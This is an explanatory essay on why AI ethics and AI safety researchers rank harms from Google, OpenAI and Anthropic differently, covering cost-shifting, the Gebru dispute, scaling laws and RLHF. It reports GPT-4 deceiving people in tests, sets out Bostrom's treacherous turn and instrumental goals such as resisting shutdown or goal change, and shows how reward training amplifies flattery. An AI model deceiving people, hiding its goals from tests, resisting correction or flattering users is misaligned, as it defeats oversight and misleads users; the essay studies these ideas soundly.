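# Why AI ethics and AI safety researchers set opposite priorities for the same AI companies

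## The two research traditions and the four questions that divide them

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do and how to prevent it. Researchers in AI ethics study the social effects of AI systems and the firms that make them, including bias, labour, accountability and power. Researchers in AI safety try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, above all from very capable ones that people cannot control. Both groups write about the same few companies, chiefly Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both think those companies endanger the public. They disagree about which dangers matter most, and one group's top priority is often among the other's lowest.

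OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one example. In *Artificial Power*, a survey of the industry for the AI Now Institute, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that OpenAI's unaccountable power, which is tied to Microsoft's, is not good for society, and they care little whether ChatGPT is useful. They object that OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) take in the user's data and ask for invasive permissions, and that its transcription tool Whisper, which doctors use in consultations, often invents whole passages when nobody is speaking. They add that OpenAI's models can leak sensitive material from their training data, a weakness the company describes as rare, and that it advertised GPT-4o as able to detect emotions from faces and voices, an ability for which they find little evidence.

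Häggström (2024), a mathematician who says his heart is mostly on the safety side, lists quite different concerns in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He writes about AI developers in general, but many of his examples come from OpenAI. He is worried because GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, already showed some skill at deceiving people. In one test he cites, it had to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Another test involved insider trading. He calls these cases isolated and fairly harmless, but he fears that a larger model will deceive broadly and systematically to pursue a goal its makers don't know about. OpenAI and its rivals would like to prevent this, but in his view nobody has yet presented a convincing plan.

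Both lists include false statements by OpenAI's models. Brennan and her co-authors treat them as defects in a product that a company sells anyway, leaving the patient to bear the consequences. Häggström considers false statements most important when they succeed in misleading people, because a system that can do this may one day escape human control.

### Where the two fields came from

Häggström recalls a November 2022 talk by Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who had just begun a year working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing, but he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this exaggerates the hostility, though less than he would like.

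*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay by Thorin Bristow, Luke Thorburn and Diana Acosta-Navas, traces AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The field is young. Kate Crawford, one of its leading scholars, told MIT Technology Review in 2021 that five years earlier she was still trying to introduce the idea that data and AI were not neutral. In 2017 she and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now, one of the first organizations to research the social implications of AI.

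AI safety has older roots in problems that researchers set out in the mid-twentieth century in control theory, the engineering of systems that steer themselves towards a target. Its present members come largely from two newer, overlapping movements. The "rationality" community formed around the study of clear reasoning, and effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of the field's members took up AI to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future.

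Because their backgrounds are so different, the two groups differ in how they talk as well as in what they conclude. Bristow and his co-authors recount anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and bluntly asked attendees why they dismissed the risk of AI that escapes control. Such questions are ordinary among safety researchers, but the ethicists felt interrogated.

### The argument from political economy

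Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets, labour and state power shape what gets made and who gains or loses. Researchers who apply it to AI companies argue that, because the companies need returns on investment, they take data and labour cheaply, release products early, and leave the resulting harms to people who have too little power to refuse.

The largest investments create the strongest need for returns. Brennan and colleagues reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI had lost $5 billion but was valued at $300 billion. Investors who accept such a price expect large returns. Microsoft, which had supplied OpenAI with cheap computing power, was entitled to 20 percent of its revenue. The agreement between the two companies even defined "artificial general intelligence", the term for AI that can do well across a wide range of domains, in financial terms. They would count it as achieved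 once AI could generate $100 billion in profits. Crawford (2021), in *Atlas of AI*, treats such priorities as normal. She writes that a for-profit company's highest responsibility is to its shareholders, so it must extract as much value as it can.

Much of that value comes from people whom the companies pay little or nothing. Developers train their systems on photographs, conversations and posts collected from the internet. They also rely on crowdworkers, who label images or check results online for pennies per task. Crawford cites an International Labour Organization survey of 3,500 such workers in 75 countries, which found that a substantial number earned less than their local minimum wage, although most were highly educated. She thinks the companies have a reason not to look closely at these conditions, since fair pay would make AI more expensive and seem less efficient. People who solve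 CAPTCHAs by clicking on pictures of cars and houses also train Google's image-recognition software for free.

The same pressure leads companies to release products early. Brennan and her co-authors say that in 2024 companies rushed out inaccurate and insecure products, and so tested them on the public. A company that delays a release bears the loss itself, but many of the mistakes in a rushed product harm other people instead.

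The argument depends mostly on the last step, shifting costs. Crawford explains it through the example of mining. In her account, mining has only ever been profitable because mine owners do not pay for poisoned rivers, sick miners or displaced towns. The harm falls on others, including people not yet born. She argues that AI companies inherit this arrangement through the lithium and rare earths in their hardware, and repeat it with data and labour.

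The clearest figures are for electricity. Technology companies negotiate special rates for their data centres, and utilities may then raise everyone else's prices to compensate. Brennan and colleagues report six rate increases in Georgia in less than two years, which raised ordinary customers' bills by 37 percent, and they attribute the rise to demand from data centres. A 2019 Indiana law exempts data centres from sales tax on energy for up to fifty years, while residents pay 7 percent. A local utility estimated that a 1,000-megawatt data centre would pay $492.6 million a year for electricity. At 7 percent, the tax on that would be about $34.5 million a year, or more than $1.7 billion over fifty years. Other customers also face a risk that is not yet reflected in their bills. Large customers' minimum contracts last two years on average, so a company can leave and the remaining customers must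 pay for the power lines and plants that the utility built for it.

People who had no part in the decision to use an AI system can lose more than money. Brennan and her co-authors describe a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had held seasonal jobs at the software company Intuit for years, with good reviews and bonuses. According to the suit, Intuit turned her down for another after an AI system assessed her video interview. A better training dataset might help the next applicant, but Crawford calls bias "a symptom of a deeper affliction", meaning that a few institutions now decide how to classify everyone else. She wants less talk of ethics and more of power.

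Two features of this argument matter for the comparison with AI safety. First, it does not depend on how capable AI is. Brennan and her co-authors wrote in 2025 that AI systems fail at many basic tasks, and those passages have aged quickly, but they also say their case holds whether or not the technology works well. By their reasoning, a very capable system controlled by the same people would give those people more power. Second, the argument could apply to almost any industry, as they admit, and this may be a weakness. They reply that AI is distinctive because it presents unequal treatment as the finding of an intelligent machine and makes the reasons hard to see or contest. That seems right about hiring software and welfare systems, but less obviously so about electricity tariffs, since an aluminium smelter with good lobbyists might get the same deal.

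### The argument from optimization

The central argument in AI safety is about the AI system and very little about who owns it. An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some goal or measure. People have to supply the goal, but human wishes are too many and too subtle to specify perfectly in code, so the goal the system pursues will differ somewhat from what its designers wanted. The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and researchers dispute whose intentions should count.

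A poorly specified goal is only a nuisance in a weak system, so the argument also needs the premise that people can build machines far better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help in taking control of the world. Häggström defends this premise by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence through crude local search. It would be strange, he says, if that process had happened to find the best possible mind. Engineers can copy evolution's methods and also study the human brain.

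Häggström then relies on two claims that he traces to Steve Omohundro's 2008 work and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, states that almost any final goal, meaning one a system pursues for its own sake, is compatible with arbitrarily high intelligence. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal doesn't hinder good planning, and a more intelligent machine would make more paperclips. High intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee good goals. Häggström adds that only a tiny fraction of possible goals prioritize human welfare, and that even a slight departure from human values could be disastrous.

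According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else, are useful for nearly every final goal. The paperclip machine can make more paperclips with more steel and energy, so it has a reason to acquire resources. It can't make any if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to improve its own abilities and to stop people from changing its final goal, since a machine with a new goal would make fewer paperclips. A machine built to make postage stamps or prove theorems would have the same reasons, even if nobody programmed it to want survival or power and it had no hatred of people.

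Bostrom argued that a system whose goals conflict with its makers' goals would do better to hide the conflict while it is weak. It would behave well in tests until it was strong enough to act openly, a change he called the "treacherous turn". If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety for the systems where safety matters most.

A common reply is that a language model produces only text and cannot act physically. Häggström answers that it can get people to act for it if it can persuade or deceive them, which is why he takes the CAPTCHA test seriously. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the more philosophical objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that killing people to make paperclips is wrong. Häggström thinks this confuses facts with values, because the machine might know that humans consider the killing wrong and still have no goal that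 gives it a reason to stop.

His answer is persuasive, but it defends only the claim that dangerous instrumental goals follow if a system has a fixed final goal and pursues it very capably. Omohundro and Bostrom developed the framework before the present generation of language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and on human ratings without ever writing down one final goal. Only tests and incidents can show whether the finished systems behave like optimizers. Häggström himself says that the framework lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem, though he thinks it has stood up to more than a decade of criticism.

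### The four cruxes

The political-economy argument implies that if a government bought OpenAI and ran it without profit, much of the pressure to underpay workers and rush out products would ease. Crawford doubts that this would be enough, and compares democratizing AI to democratizing weapons manufacturing for the sake of peace. The optimizer argument would still apply almost in full, because a public laboratory can get a goal wrong as easily as a private one. If the company instead stayed as it is but its researchers solved the alignment problem, so that every model did exactly what OpenAI intended, a safety researcher could worry much less. An ethics scholar would still be concerned, because the same investors and customers would have a tool that was easier to control.

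The two arguments do not contradict each other, so both can be sound. They overlap in at least one place, since competition gives companies a reason both to release products early and to skimp on precautions against losing control. The opposite rankings must therefore come from something else, most likely four disagreements. Each is a possible crux, meaning that settling it would change what one side concludes.

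- Where does harm originate? It may come from a company's ownership and incentives, or from the way a capable system pursues its goal whoever owns it.
- Which time horizon counts? Some people give priority to injuries that are happening now, and others to a loss of control that has not happened but might be irreversible.
- Is technology neutral? On one view an AI system is neither good nor bad in itself and only its uses are. On the other, its design and the resources that it needs already favour some uses and some owners.
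- Is it better to work inside the companies or against them? Insiders may be able to make systems safer, but they may also lend the companies their skill and good name.

The central disagreement in *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* is instead about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think that someone will eventually be able to build AI that escapes control if the technology keeps developing. Ethics scholars tend to regard the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future. This is probably the largest factual dispute between the groups, and it directly affects the question of time horizon. A person who thinks the chance is close to zero has no reason to weigh it against underpaid work or wrongful rejections, however bad the imagined outcome. Agreement on the probability would still leave some of the other questions open, including whether a company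 with OpenAI's incentives is a suitable place to work on the problem.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Häggström proposes that people stop describing AI ethics as concerned with near-term problems and AI safety with long-term ones. That description, which many writers have used, made some sense in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra published what he considers the most ambitious forecast of its time. Her median estimate for AI able to transform society was about three decades away. By 2024, he writes, estimates were often under ten years, and they tended to be shorter closer to San Francisco. Many safety researchers now fear a disaster within their own lifetimes.

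Time horizon describes AI ethics no better. Bias and inequality will be around for a long time, as Bristow and his co-authors point out, and calling them "near-term" makes the people who study them sound short-sighted. Crawford takes a longer view than most engineers. She contrasts the few years a smartphone lasts with the billions of years its minerals took to form, and she counts future generations among those the damage will harm. The question of time horizon is therefore about how to weigh a harm that has happened against one that may happen, and is a poor guide to how far ahead anybody is looking.

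### Two objections to drawing the line at all

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* that opinions about AI do not divide into two camps. Their longer essay rejects the caricature in which ethicists care about inequality, see social problems and think AI is overhyped, while safety researchers care about extinction, see technical problems and believe the hype. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether AI will speed up its own development, and whether companies profit from talk of extinction. Someone's answer to one of these questions may suggest their answer to the next but does not determine it. Concern about uncontrollable AI also crosses the usual political lines.

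The authors worry that people stop listening to each other once they have sorted themselves into two sides, and cite climate change and the Covid-19 pandemic as warnings. They also list several things the groups share, including concern about competitive pressure, weak accountability and the problem of control, and a belief that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously.

All this is a reason not to treat each field as a group with a single set of beliefs. It is a much weaker objection to comparing the two arguments, which remain distinct even when one person accepts both. Häggström says he has aspired to work in both fields. Publication records can help measure how separate the researchers are in practice.

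Bristow and his co-authors think that people exaggerate the distance between the groups, but Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks that the usual word for it, "schism", makes them sound too closely related. In a passage that OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, reproduced from her post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), she says that writers who use the word imply that the groups were once one. She also rejects the picture of two sides in a debate. In her view, one group studies actual harms, while the other spreads fears that come from fantasies about all-powerful machines.

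She has a good case on the history. AI ethics has roots in the study of algorithmic bias, while AI safety has roots in control theory and effective altruism, so they did not begin as one community. But the origin of an argument does not settle whether it is correct, so the claims about orthogonality and instrumental convergence need to be answered on their merits, as do the claims about returns and cost-shifting.

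Both names are also open to objection. "Ethics" is misleading because some of the best-known moral philosophers who work on AI belong to the safety side, and "safety" is misleading if it suggests that discrimination doesn't threaten the safety of the people who suffer it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, which would count against both names. Still, most people in the dispute use and recognize them. From here on, "AI ethics" means research on the social effects of AI systems and their makers, including work by scholars who, like Crawford, would rather talk about power. "AI safety" means research on preventing serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones that people cannot control. Both names describe kinds of work, so one person can do both.

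## Google, 2020–21: a paper on large language models and two ousted researchers

Language models grew several thousandfold between 2019 and 2021. They learn to predict words from the surrounding text, and researchers usually measure their size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later, and Google's Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021. Bender, Gebru and colleagues collected these figures in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) to ask whether the models had become too big. They also cited Dario Amodei and Daniel Hernandez of OpenAI, who reported that the computing power used for the largest systems had risen 300,000-fold in six years.

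Amodei also co-wrote the 2020 study showing that the gains from making models larger were predictable, which gave safety researchers a reason to expect dangerous systems. The ethics scholars used some of the same measurements to ask whether anyone should build larger models, while the safety researchers expected someone to build them and asked what would happen then. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the ethics paper, led Google's Ethical AI team. Both were out of the company within three months of a dispute over the paper.

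### The case against ever larger models

Bender and her co-authors begin with energy use. They cite a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues for neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs for a model and keeps the best. One such search for a translation model supposedly emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's group also estimated that improving a model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by just 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing.

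"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" focuses less on the total environmental harm than on who suffers it. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the environmental harm from English language models when nobody is building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. Crawford makes a similar argument about mining.

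They also object that nobody knows what is in the training data. Developers had collected hundreds of gigabytes of text without recording what it contained, and the collections were too large to document afterwards, a problem Bender and her co-authors call "documentation debt". Without records, a person harmed by a model has little hope of tracing the harm to its source. Bender and her co-authors propose that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as they can document.

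"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a very large collection of web text can underrepresent many people, because each stage of collection leaves some of them out. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, it trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection and added Wikipedia, where surveys found that only 8.8 to 15 percent of contributors were women or girls. Another large collection left out every page that contained any of about 400 forbidden words. Most of the words related to sex, so the rule removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people along with pornography.

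Training text also becomes dated as social movements change how people describe events. If a company can't afford to retrain its model frequently, the model will keep the older descriptions. Developers can't rely on automated tests to find and remove bias, because the tools that measure "toxicity" sometimes give a sentence a worse score just for naming a marginalized group.

The paper's title comes from its last argument. Bender and her co-authors say that a language model has no intentions and has learned only from the form of language, with no access to what the words refer to. The model joins pieces of text according to how often they go together, "without any reference to meaning", so they call it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by probability). They argue that any coherence comes from readers, who work out what words mean by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions.

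"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. As such software writes more fluently, readers get fewer clues to its errors. The paper also raises concerns that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment forums with apparent sympathizers, and that researchers were wasting years on tests that models could pass by exploiting accidental cues in the questions.

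### Google's recalculation

The 284-tonne figure was far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., April 2021) reported that the search had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Most of the authors worked at Google, which had run the search and could check its own records. Strubell's group had assumed that every trial was full-sized, but the engineers had compared designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winners. This made the group's energy estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organization. The rest of the gap came from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. Patterson and colleagues add that the original publication did not make the stand-in task obvious, and that one search can serve many later models. Google reused the winning design in its chatbot Meena, which avoided about 15 times the emissions of the search.

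Their other measurements were less favorable to Google's side of the argument. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. Bender and her co-authors had chosen a bad example, but by the time they published, an actual training run had emitted nearly twice the mistaken figure. Parameter count, however, is a poor guide to energy use. Google's GShard had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it emitted only 4.3 tonnes because it used a small fraction of them for each word.

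Patterson and colleagues also concede that most companies spend more energy running models than training them, and that expensive training shuts many researchers out. In a follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) argued that total training emissions would fall if the whole field adopted the best available practices. They may be right about training, but their argument doesn't address the cost of running the models for millions of users or who should pay. The electricity bills in Georgia are a better and more recent example of that problem than the 284 tonnes.

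### How Gebru and Mitchell left

The accounts of Gebru's departure agree on more than the public quarrel suggested. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes both her message to an internal group for women and their allies and the explanation that Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, sent to staff.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months the policy staff only asked for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. A manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who wrote it. She wrote a detailed reply, which she says Google ignored. She told her colleagues that nobody held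 the company's leaders to account, and that they should stop writing documents about diversity and look for ways to apply pressure from outside.

According to Dean, Gebru and her co-authors shared the paper one day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then decided that it left out too much relevant research, including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru replied with conditions for staying, including the names of everyone Dean and his colleague Megan Kacholia had consulted. Dean said she wrote that if Google did not meet these conditions, she would leave and agree on a final date, and that Google accepted her resignation.

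Gebru denied resigning and said that Dean had fired her over the email to her colleagues. Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru* quotes a message from Kacholia that helps explain how both sides could believe their own version. Kacholia accepted the resignation but wrote that the job should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of Gebru's email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Even if Gebru had offered to leave, Google chose the date and gave that email as the reason, so calling her departure simply a resignation is generous to the company. More than 1,200 employees signed a letter calling the affair "unprecedented research censorship", according to NDTV (2020).

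Dean had a point about efficiency, but Google published the recalculation that best supports it, which he co-wrote, only four months later. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" changed after the dispute, since it cites web data looked up in January 2021. The published version discusses smaller models and energy-saving research but keeps the 284-tonne figure.

Google began investigating Mitchell on 19 January 2021, Capacity Media reported, and fired her a month later. The company told Axios, in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell saw her dismissal as a consequence of Gebru's. In a post quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she wrote that firing Gebru had traumatized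 the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". The files reportedly concerned Gebru's departure, so the two accounts may describe the same act, which Google treated as a security breach and Mitchell saw as part of a fight over how the company had treated Gebru.

The dispute also shows in the paper's list of authors. Dean had counted four Google employees besides Gebru among the authors, but the published paper names only one of them, Mitchell, under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credited three more people whose names do not appear on the paper. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021) reported in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* that Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April 2021. These departures gave ethics scholars direct experience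 of a company controlling research on its own products.

### The scaling law

A year before the Parrots paper came out, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how language models' performance changes with size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded each one's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. A model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is low if it gave the actual token a high probability.

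When data and computing power are plentiful, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N in a simple way:

L = (K / N)^0.076

K is a constant, about 88 trillion in their experiments. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten multiplies the loss by 1/10^0.076, or about 0.84, which is a 16 percent drop. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 10 percent. At 15 billion parameters, the loss is about 1.93 and the probability about 14 percent. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, should reach roughly 20 percent if it has enough data.

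Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by only 5 percent, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many. Yet Kaplan and colleagues found no sign that the trend was weakening at the largest sizes they tested, and design details such as depth and width hardly mattered. A company could therefore train some small models, extend the line, and estimate what a much larger one would achieve before paying for it. The researchers also found that most of any increase in computing power should go into larger models, and much less into more data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with leading to models such as GPT-3.

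Kaplan and his co-authors did not discuss loss of control. Safety researchers could infer that risk from their results by adding Häggström's premise that machines can far outthink people. Until 2020 it was hard to say how anyone would build such a machine. Now there was a method that seemed to need mainly money, and dangerous capability began to look like a matter of time. Kaplan's group also warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do. A developer could therefore predict a model's loss without knowing whether the model would be able to deceive people. The group thanked the safety researcher Paul Christiano and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, among others, for comments.

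"Law" is a strong word for this result, because the researchers who reported it had no theory to explain it and calculated that it must fail at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues kept the general form but fitted different coefficients, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) recounts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions that can change with the experiment. Forecasting danger would also require showing how better prediction of text leads to particular abilities, and how those abilities lead to harmful behaviour. Models grew because companies and investors chose to keep buying computers, and Bender and her co-authors were asking them to choose differently.

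### DeepMind's attempt to gain independence

Google also owned DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. DeepMind's founders hoped to build artificial general intelligence, and they had worried about Google from the start. 9to5Google reported that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, which would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. The board's membership was secret, but all three founders were rumoured to be on it.

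DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. Its leaders suggested a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on, according to The Verge Today's account of the same report. Google had been covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to make money from it. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, about two months after it fired Mitchell. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

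DeepMind's founders sought control in response to danger from future systems, but they evidently thought ownership mattered as well as the machine's goals, since a safety researcher concerned only with those goals would have had little reason to seek it. Gebru objected to what Google's models and management were already doing to people, while the founders wanted control over a system that didn't exist yet. Their proposal would have done nothing for Sudanese flood victims or for the people missing from the training data. Google kept control in both disputes, and DeepMind has since lost more of its autonomy. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in 2026 and nobody replaced him, and engineers told Fortune (2026) that the rest of the company was gradually absorbing the laboratory. Google described his new job as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy.

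### Which claims have lasted

Most of the paper's social claims do not depend on whether language models understand language. Its complaint about undocumented data would apply equally to a model that understood every word. Its complaint about over-represented viewpoints has lost some force because companies now also train models on human ratings, which makes the share of young men on Reddit a weaker guide to what a model will write. Somebody still has to decide which ratings count, however. The warning about fluent errors has held up well. A doctor who trusts a passage that Whisper invented makes the mistake the authors described. They relied on these social claims again in 2023, in their reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

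Their claim about understanding has held up much worse. They wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating the form of language, and doubted that larger models were bringing anyone closer to machines that understand it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. AI had already settled the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most prestigious questions in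 mathematics, in September.

The paper attributes apparent understanding to readers, who imagine a writer behind the text and supply the coherence themselves. That doesn't fit this case, because a Lean checker would have rejected the proof over a single invalid step. Accidental cues in the question cannot account for the result either. No published proof existed to copy, and the mathematician Terence Tao had said that people valued the problem partly because they expected it to need new mathematics or an unknown connection between existing fields. Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude, so the model doesn't deserve all the credit, but "haphazardly stitching together" old text is no longer a believable description of its contribution.

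A defender could answer that a Lean proof is correct because of its form alone, so Claude succeeded at exactly the kind of task the paper allowed for. That is true, but the claim then puts almost no limit on what models can do, since manipulating form now includes solving the most famous problem in mathematics. A defender could also say that the paper was about systems trained only to predict text, whereas today's models have had further training. That is a fair defence of the 2021 paper, but not a reason to apply the phrase to Claude.

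Some critics have narrowed the "stochastic parrot" analogy. Salvaggio (2026) calls it "increasingly contested", and a post on his website, Cybernetic Forests, retreats from applying it to systems that act as agents. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜*, says she and her co-authors meant the phrase to name a logical error, inferring intelligence from fluent language. AI's Riemann proof does not refute this version, because no one's belief in the proof rests on its fluency. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue instead that such proofs give humans no insight. That is a serious objection about the purpose of mathematics, but it concerns mathematicians' understanding, not the model's abilities.

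In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) would rather ask what kind of work language models do, and whom it harms, than argue about whether they work. That is sensible for the social claims, which don't depend on the models being weak. But it won't settle the dispute with safety researchers, which is partly about what the models can do. Anyone who thought the risk of uncontrollable AI was negligible because language models only parrot their training data now needs another reason.

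As Williams points out, a system that can prove hard theorems might still struggle to plan a wedding, and skill at mathematics is not a desire for power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that turned the solar system into computing hardware when asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, responded to Alpöge's announcement by calling the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Claude has now helped to prove it without doing anything like what Bostrom described. That is only slight evidence against the picture of a single-minded optimizer, since a system waiting for Bostrom's treacherous turn would behave well too.

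## ChatGPT's training on human judgements: labour, flattery and the self-harm lawsuits

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what a user had asked. It had learned to predict web pages, and a web page that begins with a question may go on to another question. OpenAI's alignment team tried to fix this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes the method, cites the Stochastic Parrots paper for some of the faults the team hoped to correct, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for dangers the team was not yet addressing.

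Ethics scholars can ask who does the judging in this method and on what terms, while safety researchers can ask what a model learns when it is rewarded for approval. It may learn to flatter people. Each tradition has its own explanation for this, so flattery is a good test of where harm originates.

### From a ranking to a reward

OpenAI first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked model-written answers, between four and nine at a time. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

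The rankings train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a number called its reward. These numbers have to predict people's choices. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the estimated chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent probability of being the one a contractor prefers. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the probabilities. Training adjusts the rewards to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

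Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers, one flattering the user and one frank, and choose the flattering one 60 percent of the time. The formula fits these choices if the flattering answer's reward is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41. That number doesn't reflect why raters chose as they did, or whether those who preferred the frank answer had better reasons.

In the last step the chatbot answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person rates anything at this stage. The reward model is only an imperfect copy of people's taste, so a chatbot that follows its scores too closely can end up writing answers that score well but that people dislike. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, the one that had learned from written examples. Leaving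 out some refinements, training maximizes

reward − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new model and the earlier one give to the answer, and β sets the price of drifting.

Training can amplify a mild preference. If the earlier model chose only between the flattering answer and the frank one, and gave them equally often, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.41/β). When β is 1, the chatbot flatters 60 percent of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. When β is 0.1, it flatters 98 percent of the time. Real training involves countless possible answers and may stop well short of the optimum, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. A larger β would restrain the flattery along with every improvement the raters wanted.

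### What OpenAI gained from the method

OpenAI called the finished model InstructGPT and judged it mainly by how often people preferred its answers to GPT-3's. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given extra text in its prompt to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3.

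InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3, at a rate of 21 percent against 41 percent, in tasks such as summarizing, where the text supplied contained everything it needed. It did no better than GPT-3 on standard tests of bias, and it produced more toxic text when users asked for it. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing used in GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues welcomed this because developers may not adopt an expensive alignment method.

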